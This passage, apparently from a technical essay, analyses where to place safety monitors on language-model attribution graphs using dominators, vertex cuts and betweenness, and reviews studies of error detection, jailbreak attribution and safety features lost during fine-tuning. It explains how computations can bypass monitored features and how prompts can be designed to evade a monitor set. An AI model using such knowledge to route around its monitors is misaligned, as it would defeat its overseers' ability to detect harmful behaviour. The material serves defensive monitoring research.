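A small exploratory project from 2024 tested betweenness on features, though in a different kind of graph. The author gave GPT-2 Small prompts asking which sport a famous athlete plays and computed how much each feature contributed to the right answer. The graph linked two features if their contributions had a correlation of at least 0.7 across the prompts. The author then suppressed features one at a time and recorded the probability of the right sport.

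At a moderate steering strength, betweenness explained 15 per cent of the variance in the model's performance (adjusted $p = 0.013$). A feature's number of links explained less than 4 per cent at every strength, and none of those results was statistically significant. The relation with betweenness disappeared at high strengths, where suppressing almost any feature ruined the answer.

A link in this graph means that two features tend to matter on the same prompts, not that one influences the other. The graph's shortest paths therefore don't trace any computation, and the result doesn't carry over directly to attribution graphs. The author also warned that the findings might not be robust. Still, the yeast study also found that betweenness in a regulatory network predicted the effects of deletion better than the number of connections did.

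### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared all four measures on the same attribution graphs. Zhao and colleagues came closest by computing graph statistics, including weighted betweenness, but they used them to detect reasoning errors rather than to predict the effects of ablations.

Ameisen and colleagues have already done much of the experimental work for such a comparison. They ablated every feature on 20 prompts, so someone with their data could score the same features by path frequency and betweenness without running the model again. The comparison should include the signed path sum as a baseline, because a measure that can't beat it adds nothing to the prediction of a single ablation. Repeating the ablations with attention free to change, and comparing the results, would also show how much of each measure's error comes from frozen attention.

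Dominators and cuts need a separate test. Most features will not be dominators, so the share of path weight that bypasses each feature is more useful than a yes-or-no label. To test a cut, the researcher should ablate the whole set and compare the damage with that from ablating other sets of the same size in the same layers, including the set of features with the largest individual effects.

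## Which measure suits safety monitoring

An ablation changes the model's computation, but a monitor only reads a node's activation, so the best node to ablate may be a poor one to watch. In the example, ablating $b$ barely changes the output, but the path s–b–d–t passes through $b$ and avoids both $a$ and $c$. If we watched only $a$ and $c$, the two nodes with the largest ablation effects, we would miss anything that took this path. Self-repair matters less for monitoring, because reading a node causes no change for later layers to compensate for.

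A node can be worth monitoring even if it has no effect on the output. Suppose $s$ also feeds a feature $e$ that has no outgoing edges. Ablating $e$ doesn't change the output, but $e$ may still be active whenever an unwanted computation runs, which would make it a good detector on ordinary prompts. The detector fails if the same computation can run without activating $e$, and the graph gives us no reason to rule this out because no path to the output contains $e$.

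A safety monitor can be judged on average-case detection or worst-case coverage. Average-case detection is how often the monitor catches problems on typical prompts and how many false alarms it raises, which we can measure by testing. Worst-case coverage means that every route to the output passes through a monitored node. Good average-case detection may be enough for occasional arithmetic slips. If someone is searching for prompts that evade the monitor, we need worst-case coverage, which only dominators and vertex cuts are designed to provide.

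### Placing two sensors

If we can place only two sensors on the example graph, the simplest rule is to put them on the two highest-ranked nodes. A greedy rule picks the best node first, then the node that adds the most path weight not yet covered.

| Rule | Sensors | Absolute path weight covered | Path missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two highest influence shares | c, a | 88% | s–b–d–t |
| Two highest betweenness scores (logarithmic lengths) | c, a | 88% | s–b–d–t |
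| Greedy | c, then b or d | 92% | s–a–t |
| Minimum vertex cut | a, b | 100% | none |

Rankings do worst because they score each node separately, and the top two nodes are often on the same route. Path frequency with $k = 2$ ranks $c$ first and ties $a$ and $b$ for second, so it covers 88 or 92 per cent depending on how we break the tie.

If the target has a dominator, one sensor is enough. Software testers use dominators similarly. A coverage tool inserts probes into a program to record which blocks of instructions have run. In *Dominators, Super Blocks, and Program Coverage*, Agrawal (1994) groups blocks that always run together, so that one probe can serve the whole group. Some groups need no probe, because any run that reaches them must also reach another group that has one. In eight C programs of 1,000 to 75,000 lines, tests aimed at an average of 29 per cent of the blocks guaranteed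 that every block ran.

Dominators can save sensors in an attribution graph too. In the example, $b$ dominates $d$, so a sensor on $b$ also covers $d$.

A vertex cut covers redundant routes, but each extra sensor can add false alarms. If 20 sensors each raise a false alarm on 1 per cent of prompts, together they may do so on as many as 20 per cent. If we weight each node by its sensor's false alarm rate, the minimum-weight cut has the smallest sum of these rates, and the combined rate can't exceed that sum.

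A wide cut can also make a signal harder to detect by splitting it across many nodes. An effect of 1.0 on the output might be split into 0.05 through each of 20 nodes, too little to trigger a sensor on any one of them. A classifier that reads all 20 activations together should detect the signal better than 20 separate thresholds.

If we could read only one node per prompt, we could choose it at random from a minimum cut of $k$ nodes. Every path contains at least one of these nodes, so the one we read would lie on any given path with a probability of at least $1/k$. No other way of choosing a node guarantees a higher probability, because by Menger's theorem the graph has $k$ paths that share no intermediate node, and a single node can be on only one of them.

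Network engineers often have too few monitors to cover every route. *Maximum Betweenness Centrality* (2010) studies how to choose a limited number of nodes to maximise their group betweenness, which counts the shortest paths that contain at least one of them. *Incremental Deployment of Network Monitors Based on Group Betweenness Centrality* (Dolev, Elovici and colleagues, 2009) proves that the greedy rule achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 per cent, of the maximum coverage possible with the same number of monitors. The proof assumes that traffic is equally likely to take any of the shortest paths between two points.

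The same reasoning applies to absolute path weight, but not to influence. We count each path's weight once if at least one sensor is on the path. After each choice, we delete the chosen node and repeat the forward and backward passes to find the next one. This works well when we can place only a few sensors, though the uncovered weight may include the route we are worried about.

### What each guarantee assumes

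| Rule | Guarantee | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Dominator | One sensor is on every path from source to target | The graph contains every route |
| Vertex cut | At least one sensor is on every path | The graph contains every route, and no edge joins source and target directly |
| Greedy choice by path weight | At least 63% of the best coverage possible with that many sensors | Absolute path weight measures how much each route matters |
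| Betweenness or path frequency, one node at a time | None | – |

The assumption that the graph contains every route is the hardest to meet, because frozen attention, error nodes and pruning can all hide a bypass. For pruning, at least, the limit we found for dominators also applies to cuts. If pruning deleted 2 per cent of the absolute path weight, the cut still covers at least 98 per cent of the original total.

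A sensor in the right place must also distinguish harmful activity from harmless activity, because a high activation may have a harmless cause. In the acronym example, the features for saying "DAG" would show that the answer was coming, but little about how the model reached it. Sensors closer to the output add less to what can be learned from reading the output itself.

### One set of sensors for many prompts

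So far we have placed sensors on the graph of a single prompt. A deployed monitor has to watch a fixed set of features on every prompt, and each prompt has its own graph. The set guarantees coverage only if it cuts every one of those graphs.

Cutting each graph separately and combining the results can use more sensors than necessary. Suppose the only path in one graph runs through features $x$ and $y$, and the only path in another runs through $y$ and $z$. Two separate calculations might return $x$ and $z$, although $y$ alone cuts both graphs.

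Finding the smallest set that cuts every graph is much harder than finding one minimum cut. We can show this with the hitting-set problem, in which we are given several sets and must find the fewest elements that include at least one member of each. Any such problem can be turned into a monitoring problem:

1. Treat each element as a feature and assign it to its own layer.
2. For each set, draw a graph that is a single path from a source to a target, passing through that set's features in layer order.
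3. A group of monitored features cuts this graph exactly when it contains at least one member of the set.

The smallest group that cuts all the graphs is therefore the smallest hitting set. The hitting-set problem is NP-hard, so the monitoring problem is too, and no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. Finding a minimum cut of one graph takes only polynomial time.

The problem can be hard even for a single prompt if the same feature is active at several token positions. A minimum vertex cut treats these as separate nodes, but one sensor can monitor the feature at all of them. *The Landscape of Minimum Label Cut (Hedge Connectivity) Problem* (Xu and Faragó, 2019) discusses a similar problem in which edges carry labels and removing a label removes every edge that has it. It credits Jha, Sheyner and Wing with observing that this problem is NP-hard, also by reduction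 from hitting set. That observation came from work on attack graphs, which map the ways an intruder could move through a computer network.

Approximating the smallest label cut is also hard. *Minimum Label s-t Cut has Large Integrality Gaps* (2019) cites a proof that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a certain factor of the smallest cut, and that this factor grows faster than any power of the logarithm of the problem's size. Xu and Faragó also report a logarithmic guarantee for label cuts, but it can't hold for all graphs if this proof is right. A logarithmic guarantee does hold when we have an explicit list of $n$ paths to block. Repeatedly choosing the feature on the most unblocked paths then needs at most about $1 + \ln n$ times as many features as the best solution.

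NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many practical cases may be manageable. We could start with a few paths from each graph, find the smallest set of features that includes at least one from every path, and then search every graph for a path that contains none of them. If we find one, we add it to the list and solve again. Once no graph has such a path, the set is the smallest possible for those graphs. If any graph has a direct edge from source to target, we have to set that edge aside first, as with a single cut.

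A set that cuts every graph in a sample may still miss a path on a new prompt, so we should test it on prompts that we didn't use to choose it. If it cuts the graphs for all of 300 randomly chosen new prompts, we can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on no more than about 1 per cent of prompts of the same kind. This estimate doesn't apply to prompts that someone has designed to evade the set.

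### Detecting reasoning errors from the whole graph

Another approach is to build a new graph each time and look for signs of failure in its overall shape. Zhao and colleagues, mainly at Meta, released a version called Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV) in 2025 and revised it in 2026.

They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, solve problems step by step. After each step, they built an attribution graph from the step's last token, pruned it to keep 80 per cent of the influence, and computed a fixed list of statistics from it. A classifier used these statistics to predict whether the step was wrong. The problems came from two artificial tasks, Boolean logic and arithmetic, and from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. A larger model labelled the steps as right or wrong, and for the artificial tasks they kept only the labels that a separate program confirmed.

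Their main measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong step gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. On their scale, guessing scores 50 and a perfect detector scores 100.

| | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps that were wrong | 0.2% | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| AUROC, best alternative | 58.81 | 76.45 | 62.55 |
| AUROC, CRV | 75.87 | 92.47 | 70.17 |
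| AUROC, CRV using the graph from just before the step | 68.66 | 85.95 | 70.32 |
| Correct steps flagged when CRV catches 95% of errors | 79.17% | 37.09% | 79.61% |

CRV had the best AUROC on all three tasks. The alternatives included confidence scores based on the model's output and classifiers that read its hidden states directly, none of which scored above 56.02. The fourth row shows that a monitor could get some of the warning before the model writes the faulty step.

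Errors are rare, however, so even the arithmetic detector would raise many false alarms. Among 10,000 arithmetic steps, about 120 would be wrong. To catch 114 of them, CRV would also flag about 3,660 correct steps, or 32 false alarms for every error caught.

The statistics fall into three families. Zhao and colleagues removed one family at a time and retrained the arithmetic detector to see how much each contributed.

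| Statistics used | AUROC on arithmetic |
|---|---|
| All three families | 92.47 |
| Without topology (density, path lengths, degree and betweenness centrality) | 90.89 |
| Without global statistics (such as the number of active features and output uncertainty) | 89.62 |
| Without node statistics (influence and activation) | 88.31 |

Removing the topological statistics, which include betweenness, hurt performance least. That is weak support for betweenness as a monitoring tool, though the families of statistics may overlap, in which case removing one understates how useful it is alone. CRV also uses only the mean and maximum betweenness of each pruned graph, so the experiment doesn't test whether the node with the highest betweenness is a good place for a sensor. A simple logistic regression on the same statistics beat CRV's main classifier on Boolean logic and GSM8K, so much of the signal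 doesn't require a complicated model.

The detector also transferred poorly between tasks:

| Trained on | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.87 | 69.59 | 44.37 |
| Arithmetic | 61.58 | 92.47 | 57.04 |
| GSM8K | 45.77 | 55.11 | 70.17 |
| All three | 65.18 | 90.51 | 70.62 |

Two of these scores are worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks solved most of the problem for arithmetic and GSM8K, but it requires labelled errors from every kind of task in advance, and a safety monitor may have to catch a failure that nobody has seen yet.

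The computation CRV requires is another obstacle. Zhao and colleagues trained transcoders for the whole model on 32 high-end processors, and CRV needs a new attribution graph for every reasoning step. They say the method takes orders of magnitude more computation than the alternatives, and they present it as a research tool, not a monitor for production use.

They also used the detector to correct two errors. Given (7\*((5+9)+7)), the model multiplied 7 by 14 too early and answered 105. CRV flagged the step and an unusually strong activation late in the model, which they traced to a last-layer feature associated with multiplication. Setting that feature to zero made the model add 7 first and correctly answer 147. In the other case, the model evaluated (-(5+(4\*9))) as −42, and strengthening a multiplication feature changed the answer to the correct −41. A flagged step can therefore lead to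 a useful intervention, but two chosen cases can't show how often this works. In both cases, they chose the feature by its activation and meaning, not by its position on paths.

### Bottlenecks as warning signs

A bottleneck might itself be a sign that something has gone wrong. Retrieval-augmented generation gives a model documents to consult before it answers, but the model sometimes fails even when the documents contain the answer. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers on each of three question sets, using attribution graphs whose nodes represent token positions. The graphs for incorrect answers had shorter longest paths, fewer connections, and influence more concentrated on a single hub, as measured by the highest PageRank score.

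A detector trained on these graphs was 11.53 per cent more accurate on average than asking the model whether its answer was correct. The test set was built so that half the answers were wrong, so the detector would probably raise more false alarms per real error in ordinary use. Guo and colleagues didn't compare it with a classifier trained on the model's activations, which would be a stronger test of whether the graph is worth building.

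They then strengthened attention among the question's tokens and weakened early attention to the retrieved text. On 667 questions with both relevant and irrelevant documents, accuracy rose from 56.5 to 61.6 per cent. The improvement supports their explanation that the model had relied too heavily on text that superficially matched the question. But they adjusted whole groups of attention weights, so the result doesn't show that the hub was a good place to intervene.

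*Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (2026) similarly links false or unsupported answers to bottlenecks in the graph of attention between tokens. It finds them with Ricci curvature, a geometric measure that is low where few alternative routes connect neighbouring parts of a graph. But the exact pattern differed across three model families, much as CRV's patterns differed between tasks.

Real failures may also be too varied to sort by graph structure. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examines 57 failures in instruction following, coding and mathematics, with detailed attribution graphs for 23 of them. No single structural measure divided the failures into clear categories. Sorting failures is a different task from distinguishing them from successes, but this result makes it less likely that one graph statistic could detect failures of every kind.

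*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (Wagle, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) studied attacked prompts and found that rerouting of paths tracked failures in a small sample. In a larger sample, the rerouting measure was zero for every pair, so it could not confirm the result. The study also found that ablating the top features did not help.

### Keeping monitors current when the model changes

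Further training can change which features a model uses, so a monitor that worked before an update may miss something afterwards. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) tried to prevent this by holding safety features in place. They studied three small open models trained on data the models had generated themselves. Without any safeguard, the models' refusal rates on harmful requests fell from 96–99 per cent to roughly 70–75 per cent over 500 training steps.

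To choose the features, they measured how much each one contributed to refusals on 1,429 harmful prompts from three datasets and kept those that mattered in all three. They did this once, before training, and then penalised changes in the chosen features' activations during training. Refusal rates stayed above 95 per cent, and the models improved at their tasks about as much as without the penalty. At the recommended penalty strength, the models refused fewer than 18 per cent of harmless requests.

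The selected features made up only 1.2 to 1.8 per cent of the total, but in a layer with 163,840 features, as in the Qwen-3 transcoders described earlier, even 1.2 per cent is nearly 2,000 features to monitor. Setting the selected features to zero lowered one model's refusal rate on new harmful prompts from 96.2 to 48.7 per cent, while random sets of the same size had no consistent effect. The features clearly matter, but the model still refused about half of the requests without them, so removing them evidently doesn't block every route to a refusal.

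This is partly because Liu and colleagues kept the features that matter in every dataset, rather than looking for a set that hits every path. Suppose three prompts each have one path, through features {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}. No feature is on all three paths, so the intersection is empty, but any two of the features are enough to cut all three paths. An intersection is good for finding features that many prompts share, while a hitting set also covers routes that only some prompts use.

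Even if activations are held steady, training could create a new route that avoids them, so it is safer to look for the relevant features again after each update. *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for detecting and repairing lost safety behaviour, locates safety circuits in any fine-tuned model the user supplies. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes refitting a monitor's probes after fine-tuning and then evaluating the monitor again.

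We may not need to replace every sensor when the graph changes. Dolev and colleagues simulated computer networks that grew from 100 to 2,000 nodes, with enough monitors to intercept 95 per cent of the traffic. Keeping the old monitors and adding new ones required 2 per cent more monitors on average than starting again, and never more than 6 per cent. A language model is a harder case, because a feature's meaning can change during training, whereas a network monitor still reads traffic at the same point. If we have checked that the old sensors still detect what they should, we can give them a weight of zero and compute a minimum-weight cut of the new graph. The cut shows which sensors we need to add so that every path passes through a sensor, with the least added weight.
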